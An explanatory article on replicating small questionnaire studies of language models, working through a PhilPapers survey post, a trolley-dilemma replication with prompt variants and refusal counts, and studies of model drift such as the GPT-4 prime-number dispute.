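# Replication and validity of small survey studies of large language models

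## What a survey study of a language model is and what replicating it means

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to respond as an assistant, as in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Because these models answer questions in ordinary language, researchers can give them questionnaires. In a survey study, a researcher puts fixed questions or scenarios to one or more models and draws a conclusion from the answers. Researchers have used such studies to examine political bias, personality traits, moral dilemmas and philosophical positions.

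A small survey study is cheap, and one person can run it in an afternoon. Many claims about how models behave therefore rest on a single study with a few questions, a few models and one answer to each question. Replication is the usual way to find out whether such a result would appear again, and evidence from other fields gives some reason to doubt that it would. Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, counted 190 claims from the social and behavioural sciences that six projects had retested, and only 90 (47%) replicated. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, argued that research on model behaviour is heading for a similar problem.

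### How a model produces an answer

A model writes its answer one token at a time. A token may be a whole word or part of one. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A fifty-word answer therefore takes at least fifty draws, and a different draw early on can change the rest of the answer. Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, which adds draws.

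A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters each draw. The software raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose a model gives "push" a probability of 30% and "don't push" 70%. At temperature 1 the draw follows those figures. At 0.5 the split becomes roughly 16% to 84%, and at 2 it becomes roughly 40% to 60%. At temperature 0 the software takes the most probable token.

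A single answer can mislead at either temperature 0 or temperature 1. At temperature 0, a model that gives "don't push" a probability of 70% would answer "don't push", and so would a model that gives it 99%, so the answer hides a considerable difference between them. At temperature 1, the first model would answer "push" three times in ten, so one answer may not show which option it favours. A run, the unit for counting answers, is one answer from a model to one prompt in a fresh conversation.

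### What the researcher controls

The prompt is all the text sent to the model, including instructions and answer options. Part of it may be a system prompt, which gives standing instructions before the user's message. In a chat product, the company writes a system prompt that users do not normally see, chooses the settings and may add notes from the user's earlier conversations. Researchers who send requests from their own code, through a programming interface, can make more of these choices themselves.

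It also lets the researcher name a model version, meaning one fixed, dated release. The documentation from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, includes an example request for "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929", where the last eight digits are a date. A product name is less precise because a company can attach it to different releases over time. Two researchers who both report on "GPT-4o" may therefore have questioned different releases. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) observe in *Counting (on) large language models* that much of the literature takes for granted what counts as one model but has no framework for counting them.

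Some settings are no longer available in newer models. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores. A researcher therefore cannot use that model to repeat an older study at temperature 0.

### One prompt and five models

In January 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong, *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, reported a very small survey study. The PhilPapers Survey is a questionnaire that David Bourget and David Chalmers gave to fellow philosophers. The post's author put forty of its questions to DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2 with the same prompt: "How would you answer these philosophical questions if you had opinions on them?" The post lists one answer per model to each question, two hundred in all.

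All five models accepted compatibilism (the view that free will can exist in a deterministic world), moral realism (the view that there are moral facts independent of opinion) and physicalism about the mind. They would also all switch a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one person instead of five. All except Gemini took only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put money in that box only if it predicted that the player would leave a second box untouched.

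The answers also contain disagreements. In the footbridge case, the way to save five people from the trolley is to push a man off a bridge. GPT-4o answered "Push" and the other four answered the opposite. That one word could depend on several things:

- **Chance.** With one answer per question, nobody can tell a firm tendency from an unusual draw.
- **The opening words.** "If you had opinions" asks for a hypothetical stance and so makes a refusal less likely. *The AIs seem like EAs* (2026), another very small study, shows how much such a phrase can do. Its author asked which jobs are morally best and typically got no concrete advice. An added sentence telling the model to pick an answer using its best judgment produced definite recommendations.
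- **The other questions.** The phrase "these philosophical questions" suggests that each model received the whole list at once, so that its earlier answers were already in the text when it reached the footbridge. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), in *QSTN*, a software tool for giving questionnaires to models, compared this format with one question per conversation. In a simulation of American survey respondents, the format changed how closely the answers of one large model matched those of real groups by about 8%.
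- **The answer options.** In earlier tests that Kreutner and colleagues describe, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, picked the same option more than 20 times as often when it stood last in the list instead of first. Larger models were steadier.
- **The version and the means of access.** The post gives product names, without dated releases, temperature or system prompt.

An answer like "Push" needs no interpretation, but someone has to decide whether Gemini's "Leaning towards nominalism" counts as nominalism and how to classify its "combination of consequentialism and deontology".

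As a rough check, a second forum post, *LLMs views on philosophy 2026* (2026), gave the survey to a newer set of models that still included GPT-4o, five times each at the default temperature. In every run, every model switched the trolley, as in 2025, and none pushed the man off the footbridge. GPT-4o's earlier "Push" now looks like an unusual draw or an effect of the 2025 prompt, but five runs are too few to settle it. If GPT-4o answered "Push" one time in five, it would still give no "Push" in five runs about a third of the time.

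### Studying a model and simulating people

The same questionnaire can also be used to test how well models simulate particular people. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) gave seven models the professional profiles of 277 real philosophers, had each model answer as each philosopher would, and compared the results with the philosophers' own answers. Answers to a given question varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much among the real philosophers as among the simulated ones.

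That uniformity is a failure in a simulation, because the simulated philosophers should disagree as much as the real ones do. A study of the model itself doesn't have to match human disagreement, so if GPT-4o gives the same answer in a hundred runs, that is a finding about GPT-4o. Simulation studies such as Kreutner and colleagues' are still useful evidence of how much a model's answers change when the format changes.

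### Three levels of claim

The 2025 post could support claims of very different strength. The weakest is that this version gave this answer to this prompt. One saved conversation is enough to establish that, provided the researcher recorded the prompt and the version. Different answers in later runs would not make it false.

Saying that a model tends to answer a certain way is a claim about probabilities, so it needs repeated runs. In the 2026 post, GPT-4o rejected immortality in four of five runs, so a study with one run could have reported either answer. However, repeated runs of one prompt only establish a tendency in response to that prompt. To say that GPT-4o tends to reject immortality, a researcher also needs prompt variants, which are changed versions of the prompt intended to keep the question the same.

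A claim that language models in general tend to do something requires all this for many models, and some reason to think those models represent the rest. Agreement among five models is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers train on overlapping text with similar methods. The philosopher David Freeborn also gave the PhilPapers Survey to a range of models and found that most of them often agreed with each other even where philosophers are divided, according to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*.

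Much larger studies have difficulties at this level too. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor about time. The answers fell into two main clusters, and the researchers concluded that models are converging on an "Artificial Hivemind". *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) collected 750 new metaphors from 15 models and questioned the measurement, arguing that answers can pass a similarity threshold because they all respond to the same prompt in a similar style, even if their ideas differ.

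### Reliability and construct validity

That dispute is about construct validity, which is how well a measurement captures the trait it is said to measure. Reliability is how consistent the results are when someone repeats the measurement or alters it slightly. If GPT-4o answers the footbridge question the same way in 50 runs, and again with the two options in reverse order, the measurement is reliable. But we might still learn nothing from the answer about how the model would treat a moral conflict in a real task.

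The 2025 post contains a small example of doubtful construct validity. GPT-4o answered that personal identity depends on psychological continuity and not on having one unchanging body. Asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter, it answered "Death", because the new body is a replica. The other four models also took the psychological view but answered "Survival". A philosopher could reconcile GPT-4o's two answers, but a researcher who reads the first as the model's view of personal identity would have to explain the second. Freeborn advises caution about the word "beliefs" for similar reasons. He notes that models often play a role the prompt suggests and may shift under pressure in conversation. He still thinks the surveys are informative about the positions models express in the settings where most people use them.

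### Four ways to repeat a study

"Replication" covers several activities, and they answer different questions.

| Type | What the researcher does | What it shows if the result holds | What it can mean if the result fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Re-analyses the original data | The reported numbers follow from the data | The report contains an error, or the result depends on a choice in the analysis |
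| Direct replication | Collects new answers with the original prompts and settings | Chance is an unlikely explanation of the first result | One of the two studies had an unusual draw, or a condition changed unnoticed |
| Conceptual replication | Tests the same claim with different prompts, items or measures | The finding does not depend on one method | The claim is false or too broad, or the new method measures something else |
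| Extension | Adds conditions that the original lacked, such as new models or languages | The claim holds more widely | The claim has a limit, and the original result may still stand |

Reproduction takes the least work. Anyone can check the five observations in the 2025 post against its printed answers, and all five are correct. Reproduction can also undermine a study's claims. One well-known study reported that emotional phrases such as "This is very important to my career" improved models' performance by 115%. Vaugrante and colleagues calculated an average improvement of 2.58% from its published figures. The original study had emphasised the best-performing phrase instead of the average over all the phrases.

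According to *Epistemic Functions of Replicability in Experimental Sciences*, a successful direct replication makes a statistical accident a very unlikely explanation of the first result. It doesn't rule out a bad prompt as the explanation, because if the wording produced the answer the first time, the same wording will probably produce it again. Repeating a survey at temperature 0 with the same model version also provides little evidence about chance, because that setting removes most of the randomness in the answers.

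Failed replications are harder to interpret. Nosek and Errington give three possible explanations: the original result was a false positive, the replication was a false negative, or the two studies differed in some condition that matters. Their example is Otto Loewi's experiment on frogs, which showed that nerves act through chemicals. Later attempts to replicate it failed until researchers realised that Loewi had used winter frogs, whose hearts respond differently from those of summer frogs. An unannounced change of model version could mislead a replicator in the same way.

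This problem is worse for conceptual replications, because their conditions differ by design. Vaugrante and colleagues tested the claim that adding "Let's think step by step" makes models reason better. The original study had reported an average accuracy gain of about 36%. They used 750 tasks of their own choosing and six mostly newer models, and found no average gain. Newer models often reason step by step without the instruction, which might explain the difference, but the result also held for GPT-3.5, which often does not. They concluded that the original claim either is wrong or does not generalise, and the experiment cannot show which.

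Nosek and Errington object that many studies labelled "conceptual replication" count in favour of a claim when they succeed but never count against it when they fail. They propose that researchers commit, before seeing the results, to whether an inconsistent outcome would reduce confidence in the claim. Someone who plans to ask GPT-4o the footbridge question in Swahili could write down in advance whether "Don't push" would count against the claim that GPT-4o tends to push, and the study is an extension if it would not.

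## Re-running one study and changing its prompt

*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 2025) reported that a newer OpenAI model gave more utilitarian answers than an older one to two well-known moral dilemmas. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) directly replicated the study by putting the same two questions to four OpenAI models, then extended it by changing the wording. It involves so few questions that a reader can follow each step.

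### The dilemmas and the original result

Both dilemmas ask whether to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley. In the trolley problem, the sacrifice means pulling a lever to divert the trolley, and in the footbridge dilemma, it means pushing a large person off a bridge to block the trolley's path. Utilitarianism judges an act by its consequences for everyone's welfare, so it favours the sacrifice in both cases. Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they lead to a better outcome. Pushing someone to their death to use their body is a standard example, while pulling the lever is a less clear one.

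Researchers therefore count "Yes" as the utilitarian answer to both questions. That answer is a better sign of utilitarianism in the footbridge case, because most people would pull the lever but would not push, as Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) point out in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*.

Pfeffer and colleagues started from the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory, which links people's utilitarian judgments to deliberation and their deontological judgments to emotion. If something similar holds for language models, a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, might be more utilitarian than a model that answers at once. They compared the reasoning model o1-mini (version 2024-09-12) with GPT-4o (version 2024-08-06), which does not reason first, and ran each dilemma 1,000 separate times on each model at the default settings.

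The trolley prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem" and asked "Should I pull the lever?" It then told the model to answer only Yes or No and to give the number of deaths, to check that the model had understood the case. The footbridge prompt had the same form but asked "Should I push the person off the bridge?"

Many answers did not follow the instruction, so the researchers sorted the answers into four categories: "Yes", "No", "Other" if the answer discussed the difficulty of the dilemma without choosing, and "N/A" if it flatly declined to help. "Other" and "N/A" are both refusals in the sense that the model picks neither option.

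On the trolley problem, o1-mini answered Yes in 99.2% of runs and GPT-4o in 41.5%. On the footbridge dilemma, o1-mini answered Yes in 40.1% and GPT-4o in 0%. Pfeffer and colleagues called this "clear evidence for a systematic shift in ethical stances". They asked whether smarter models might be more susceptible to utilitarian arithmetic and whether developers might have introduced their own moral views. They acknowledged testing only two dilemmas and one company's models, without varying the prompts.

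Two of the three had already seen how much wording can matter. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel and colleagues asked it in several ways whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers favored the sacrifice and others opposed it.

### The original prompts on newer models

A direct replication should use the original models, but one of them, o1-mini, was no longer available. OpenAI shut it down on 27 October 2025, eight weeks before the study came out, according to the company's list of retirement dates, *Deprecations*. Himmelreich replaced it with its closest successor, o3-mini, and added a second reasoning model, o3. The same version of GPT-4o was still available.

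He also added GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model that does not reason before answering. This was useful because GPT-4o and o1-mini differ in more than reasoning, so a gap between them could have many causes. A second model without reasoning gives some idea of how much such models differ from one another.

On 5 March 2026 he sent each prompt to each model 1,000 times, again at the default settings. The table gives percentages of runs, with Other and N/A added together as refusals.

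| Study and model | Trolley: Yes | Trolley: No | Trolley: refusal | Footbridge: Yes | Footbridge: No | Footbridge: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfeffer and colleagues, GPT-4o | 41.5 | 30.7 | 27.8 | 0.0 | 89.0 | 11.0 |
| Pfeffer and colleagues, o1-mini | 99.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 40.1 | 19.4 | 40.5 |
| Himmelreich, GPT-4o | 30.3 | 20.7 | 49.0 | 0.1 | 96.1 | 3.8 |
| Himmelreich, GPT-4o-mini | 99.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 92.3 | 0.0 |
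| Himmelreich, o3-mini | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 8.1 | 88.5 |
| Himmelreich, o3 | 87.2 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 10.2 | 37.1 | 52.7 |

The re-run reproduced the trolley pattern. When the reasoning models answered, they nearly always answered Yes to pulling the lever, while GPT-4o answered Yes in less than a third of its runs. But GPT-4o-mini answered Yes as often as o1-mini had, even though it doesn't reason first, so reasoning may not explain the difference.

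GPT-4o's Yes rate was 11 points lower in the replication than in the original study, although the model version, prompt and settings were the same. With 1,000 runs in each study, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points. GPT-4o refused to answer much more often in the replication, which explains most of the difference. Excluding refusals, Yes made up 57% of answers in the original study and 59% in the replication.

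The footbridge result was much weaker than before. Both newer reasoning models refused in most runs, and when they chose, they usually chose No, whereas o1-mini had usually chosen Yes. They still chose Yes more often than GPT-4o, which did so once in 1,000 runs, and Himmelreich counts this as a qualitative match. The match is loose, because GPT-4o-mini chose Yes more often than o3-mini.

### Seven versions of the trolley question

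Himmelreich suspected that GPT-4o's low Yes rate on the trolley problem came from the prompt. The original wording puts Yes before No. It also names the dilemma without describing it, which might call up a memorised response. And "Should I...?" asks for personal advice, which might trigger a safety refusal or make the model agree with the user. He wrote six prompt variants to test these suspicions:

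- **Reversed order** asks for "No or Yes".
- **Described** sets out the scenario in full and keeps "Should I pull the lever?"
- **Described and reversed** combines these two changes.
- **Permissible** keeps the name of the dilemma and asks "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?"
- **Should you** changes only the pronoun.
- **Negated** asks whether the user should *not* pull the lever, so that "No" becomes the utilitarian answer.

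On 14 March he ran these variants and the original prompt 100 times each. The table shows how many of each 100 runs favoured pulling the lever, regardless of the word used for that answer.

| Prompt | GPT-4o: pull | GPT-4o: don't pull | GPT-4o: refusal | GPT-4o-mini: pull | o3-mini: pull | o3: pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 17 | 69 | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| Reversed order | 14 | 14 | 72 | 88 | 100 | 94 |
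| Described | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| Described and reversed | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Permissible | 99 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Should you | 38 | 59 | 3 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Negated | 55 | 1 | 44 | 9 | 100 | 89 |

GPT-4o's utilitarian score rose from 14% to 99% when "Should I...?" became "Is it morally permissible...?", and its refusals disappeared. The original study had compared the share of Yes answers among all runs, so each refusal lowered GPT-4o's score as much as a No. Pfeffer and colleagues also reported results without the N/A answers, but these still included the "Other" answers, which far outnumbered the N/A answers for GPT-4o.

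Reversing the options made almost no difference to GPT-4o, but this does not hold generally. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral judgments.

Himmelreich attributes the refusals to the request for advice, but his own variants suggest that this is not the whole explanation. The described version also asks "Should I pull the lever?", and GPT-4o answered Yes every time. The advisory question drew refusals only when the prompt named the dilemma without describing it. Some refusals may have occurred simply because the prompt lacked details that a full description supplies. Of the 490 refusals that GPT-4o gave on 5 March, 54 contained no refusal language, and most of those asked for more details of the scenario. In others, GPT-4o apologised that it could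 not answer "without additional specific details".

The "Should you" variant removed nearly all the refusals, yet GPT-4o then answered No more often than Yes. If the refusals had only hidden a utilitarian preference, that preference should have appeared here too. So the permissibility wording probably did more than remove refusals, though the "Should you" wording may also have changed the question, since "you" could mean the model itself.

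One reason is that calling an act permissible is a weaker claim than saying someone should do it. Many people who reject utilitarianism think that pulling the lever is permissible without thinking that anyone should do it. The choice of word also affects human answers. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, asked 660 people to judge sacrificial dilemmas in several different terms. Participants judged the utilitarian option more harshly when asked whether the agent should choose it than when asked whether it was impermissible. GPT-4o's 99% on this variant is therefore weaker evidence than its 100% on the described one, which kept the original question.

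GPT-4o-mini is a less convincing counterexample to the reasoning explanation because it also answered "Yes" in 91 of 100 runs of the negated prompt, where "Yes" meant leaving the lever alone. Himmelreich acknowledges this result and says it isn't clear what to make of the model. Its near-perfect utilitarian score may partly reflect a tendency to answer "Yes" to trolley questions. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim provide other evidence against the reasoning explanation. They compared the decisions of GPT models and people on the trolley problem and similar dilemmas, and described GPT-4, which has no separate reasoning stage, as "outright utilitarian".

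### The footbridge dilemma

Himmelreich used four of the wordings for the footbridge dilemma. Each cell shows how many of 100 runs favoured pushing, opposed it or refused to answer, in that order.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 / 97 / 3 | 7 / 93 / 0 | 2 / 12 / 86 | 5 / 40 / 55 |
| Reversed order | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 2 / 46 / 52 | 6 / 66 / 28 |
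| Described | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 71 / 29 / 0 | 43 / 27 / 30 |
| Permissible | 0 / 100 / 0 | 92 / 8 / 0 | 53 / 47 / 0 | 9 / 88 / 3 |

Part of the original finding held when the prompt described the scenario. The reasoning models favoured pushing in 71% and 43% of runs, and the other two models never did. This is the best evidence in either paper that OpenAI's reasoning models are more willing to endorse the utilitarian choice. It comes from the more telling dilemma, and the question is still worded "Should I...?"

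The difference shrinks or reverses with other wordings. The reasoning models favoured pushing in only 2 to 6 runs out of 100 on the original and reversed prompts. On the permissibility question, o3 favoured pushing in 9 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 92, the highest rate in the table. GPT-4o-mini never favoured pushing when the prompt described the case and asked "Should I...?", which is another sign that the two questions are not equivalent.

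Researchers also cannot use a simple rule to reassign the refusals to other answers. When Himmelreich reversed the order of the options, o3-mini's refusals fell from 86 to 52 and its No answers rose by the same amount. When he described the scenario, the refusals fell to zero and most of the difference went to Yes. A researcher who excludes the refusals given to the original prompt, or assumes they all stand for one particular answer, would be guessing.

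Himmelreich concludes from the trolley results that reasoning makes answers more robust. That holds for the lever case, where o3-mini gave the same answer in every run. In the footbridge case, GPT-4o's answers were steady, while the reasoning models' answers changed with the wording.

### What the replication settled

The replication undermines the original interpretation of the trolley result. GPT-4o's 41.5% seemed to reflect a moral stance that reasoning had changed. But the same version of GPT-4o chose the lever every time when the prompt described the case, so the low figure cannot show how it responds to the dilemma in general. The original numbers may still be correct, since nothing in the replication suggests that Pfeffer and colleagues miscounted.

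Several of the original paper's observations held up. With the original trolley prompt, GPT-4o again gave mixed answers and often refused, and the reasoning models again almost always chose the lever when they made a choice. GPT-4o again rejected the push. The original paper's advice to monitor models continuously also looks better now, and Himmelreich endorses it.

The replication could not test whether o1-mini would still favour pushing in 40% of runs. The lower rates of o1-mini's successors could reflect different training, stricter safety filters or some other change. No one can now find out whether o1-mini's answers depended on the wording. But Himmelreich re-examined the original data and found 28 footbridge runs that provide little evidence about o1-mini's ethics, because it had mistaken the question for a real crisis and recommended mental health resources.

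It is also unclear whether reasoning makes models more utilitarian in general. Neither paper isolates the effect of reasoning, because the models differ in other ways too. A better experiment would test one model with reasoning on and off, and change nothing else.

### Applying the same standards to the replication

A replication can have the same weaknesses as the study it tests. Himmelreich criticises studies that use one prompt on one occasion, but he ran each of his own variants in a single session, mostly with one phrasing for each idea. A hundred runs give a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a jump from 14% to 100% but too large to distinguish between o3's results of 5% and 9% on the footbridge case.

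More surprisingly, the results also differed between dates. GPT-4o answered Yes to the original trolley prompt 30% of the time on 5 March and 14% on 14 March, with the same version and settings. The rate had barely changed within the first session. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters or servers, but he had not saved the identifier that might have shown this. Because he ran the original prompt again alongside the new variants, he did not have to compare them with the results from 5 March, which would have mixed the effect of the wording with the effect of the date.

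Some variants also changed more than one thing. "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" removes the first person as well as the word "should". The supplement lists the described and permissibility versions without the request for the number of deaths, but it abbreviates some prompts, so the models may have received that request. If they did not, its absence could be another reason GPT-4o stopped refusing.

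Himmelreich acknowledges that he did not register his plan in advance, and he recommends that others do so. He collected replication data from 16 models from four companies but reported only on OpenAI's, so his paper does not show whether the other companies' models behaved the same way. He plans to release all the data on publication.

The paper's text contradicts its tables in a few places. The text says that no trolley variant made the reasoning models refuse, but o3 refused in 14 of 100 runs of the original prompt. It also gives GPT-4o-mini's footbridge rate as 0% on every wording except the permissibility question, but the table shows 7% for the original wording. Neither of these errors affects the main conclusions.

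Himmelreich's claim that all four models "converge on utilitarian answers" is too strong. It fits the described and permissibility variants, but GPT-4o mostly answered No to the "Should you" variant, which appears only in the supplement. His more cautious statement, that no single wording gives privileged access to a model's disposition, fits his data better.

Pfeffer and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. They might reasonably point out that people who want advice do ask "Should I...?", and that refusals are part of the response they get. They suggest in their paper that not giving a plain Yes or No may show an awareness of moral ambiguity. Himmelreich argues that refusal rates which change within nine days are poor evidence of any moral stance. Both points can be right, because a study of the advice users get should count refusals, while a study of a model's moral preferences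 needs a way to measure those preferences despite refusals.

Little time remains to check the replication with the same models. OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of o3-mini for 23 October 2026. A later OpenAI list gives shutdown dates of 11 December 2026 for o3 and 14 January 2027 for the versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini that Himmelreich used.

### The procedure, step by step

The same order of work suits most small survey studies.

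1. State the claim in a form that could turn out false. "ChatGPT is becoming more utilitarian" is too vague. "OpenAI's reasoning models recommend pushing more often than its other models do" is specific enough to test. Decide at this stage how refusals will count and which result would lower confidence in the claim. Register the plan if possible.

2. Recover the materials. A replicator needs the exact prompts (including the order of the options and any closing instruction), the dated model versions, the settings, the number of runs, the coding rules and the raw answers. Recalculate the published percentages from those answers before collecting new ones. Check which models are still available. If one has gone, choose a substitute and report it as a substitute, because a different result may then come from the model.

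3. Run the original prompts unchanged. Use at least as many runs as the original study, and save every full answer with its date, the model version that the company's system returned and any identifier for the server configuration. Read a sample before counting. Himmelreich's refusal detector would have missed answers from o3, for instance, because that model writes curly apostrophes and the search patterns used straight ones. Compare the whole distribution of answers with the original. GPT-4o's Yes rate alone would not have revealed that the main change was in its refusals.

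4. Name the rival explanations. Go through the prompt phrase by phrase and ask what else could have produced the answer. Then write down what each explanation predicts. If a request for advice is enough to cause refusals, they should continue when the prompt describes the scenario and still asks "Should I...?" If missing details cause them, the description should make them disappear.

5. Change one thing at a time, and run the original prompt again in the same session for comparison. To find out why the permissibility question had such a large effect, one could ask "Is it permissible for me to pull the lever?", which keeps the first person, and "Should someone pull the lever?", which keeps "should". Include at least one variant that reverses the meaning of Yes and No, to catch models that agree with everything. Combine changes only after testing each of them separately. A hundred runs per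 variant is enough to detect large effects, and smaller ones need more.

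## Re-running a study after the model has been updated or withdrawn

Himmelreich could not put the trolley questions to o1-mini because OpenAI had shut it down. This is a common obstacle to direct replication, which needs the original model under the original conditions. With a commercial model, the company decides how long each stays available. By the time someone tries to repeat a study, the model name in the paper may refer to a different model or to none, and the company may have changed the hidden instructions sent with each question.

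### What a model's name covers

When Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) examined the problem in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, GPT-4o had three dated versions, and the version behind the short name could change with each release. A chat product's answers also depend on the system prompt as well as the model, and the product may add web search and filters that replace some answers.

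A researcher who sees only the final text cannot tell which part of the system was responsible for it. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem. If ChatGPT stopped answering the footbridge question tomorrow, the cause could be new training, a new system prompt or a new filter.

A dated version name removes some of this uncertainty. When users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the company's servers all load the same file, which never changes, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog. But the software that runs the file can change. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison relays Anthropic's report that a faulty update to this software made some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours in August 2025. A survey study run during that time could have recorded degraded answers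 under the correct version name. Something similar may explain why GPT-4o's Yes rate in Himmelreich's replication fell from 30% to 14% in nine days.

### The dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers

In the summer of 2023, many users believed that ChatGPT was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested this by comparing the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One test consisted of 500 questions about whether a number, such as 17077, is prime. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step before answering.

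GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 821 characters to about four, because the June version answered "No" without working through the steps. Many readers took the result as proof that GPT-4 had lost much of its ability.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noticed that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so the right answer was always "Yes". A model would therefore score 100% if it always answered "Yes" and 0% if it always answered "No", regardless of its ability to do arithmetic. Himmelreich's negated prompt guards against the same problem.

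Narayanan and Kapoor then tested the models on 500 non-prime numbers. Each was the product of two primes above 30, so the last digit could not reveal the answer. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always labelled these numbers prime too, and the June version nearly always labelled them not prime. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. On a test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, a model that nearly always gives the same answer would get about half right.

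They distinguished capability, what a model can do given a suitable prompt, from behaviour, how it responds to a particular prompt. They expected behaviour to vary because a company can change it cheaply with further training. They found that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but saw no evidence that the model had lost a capability. In slides from October 2023, they added that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the capability.

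The saved answers supported their reading. Chen and colleagues had published every response, so Narayanan and Kapoor could see that when asked about 19997, the March version listed more than thirty possible divisors and then called the number prime without dividing by any of them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that the line between doing the calculation and imitating it is unclear.

A later version of the paper by Chen and colleagues complicates the claim that the March version of the model was only guessing. The model had correctly rejected non-primes with an obvious factor, such as 9175, a kind that Narayanan and Kapoor had left out. The later paper also adds a task in which models count the "happy numbers" in a short interval, where always giving the same answer would not earn a high score. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually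 gives 1.

GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. In June it usually answered "1" without showing any steps, and always answering "1" would have been right about a third of the time. Without the instruction to think step by step, the two versions did about equally well, at 27% in March and 32% in June, so accuracy fell because the instruction had stopped working. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, although they did not show that another prompt would have restored the March performance.

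The most useful result for survey research is the drop in GPT-4's response rate on 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls, from 97.6% in March to 22.1% in June. One question asked whether the United States would become more or less important in the world over the next 30 years. The March version chose "less important", and the June version replied that it had no personal opinions.

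The March and June versions of GPT-3.5 both answered nearly all the questions, but 27% of the opinions changed between them. Chen and colleagues ran each version twice to find out how much of this was chance. The two runs disagreed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so chance explains only a small part of the change. A paper on GPT-3.5's political opinions could have gone out of date in three months.

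### Tracking one version for a month

Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI had released under different dates, so their results cannot show whether a model changes while its version name stays the same. LiveNerf, an open-source project, has looked for that kind of change in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Its creator, NinjaHawk, started collecting answers about two and a half days after the model's launch in September (*We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, 2026).

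He began by asking the model 2,336 questions from mathematics competitions and other difficult tests, four times each. The model got about 97% of them right every time or wrong every time. Those questions were no use for detecting a small change in the model, which would probably not alter the answers. He kept 78 questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and asked them every day with fixed prompts and settings.

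The same reasoning applies to opinion questions. A small shift would show up sooner in GPT-4o's divided answers to the trolley problem than in its nearly unanimous "No" to the footbridge problem.

Averaging over ten days smooths out daily swings. Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, which served as the baseline, then 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. To find out whether the test could detect a real change, NinjaHawk also made three changes on purpose. Twice he lowered the model's effort setting, which controls how much it reasons, and once he substituted an older model, Claude Opus 5. The table gives each change with its standard error, which is the typical size of the error that chance introduces into an estimate. (The changes for the two later periods differ slightly from what one gets by subtracting the accuracies.)

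| Comparison | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Change in length of output |
|---|---|---|
| Days 11–20 against days 1–10 | +0.7 ± 1.8 | +3% |
| Days 21–30 against days 1–10 | −1.5 ± 1.8 | +1% |
| Medium effort against high | −4.2 ± 3.9 | −26% |
| Low effort against high | −8.3 ± 4.5 | −62% |
| Claude Opus 5 against Opus 5.5 | −3.8 ± 6.3 | −23% |

Both later periods differ from the baseline by less than one standard error, so they show no sign of a decline. But the design could reliably detect only changes of about 6.6 points or more over ten days. None of the three deliberate changes produced a difference in accuracy that met the 99% confidence threshold NinjaHawk had set in advance. The tests of those changes used fewer answers than the ten-day periods did. Even so, if replacing Opus 5.5 with Opus 5 really lowers accuracy by 3.8 points, a ten-day period would usually miss the swap.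 NinjaHawk therefore claims only that he has detected no sustained change on these questions.

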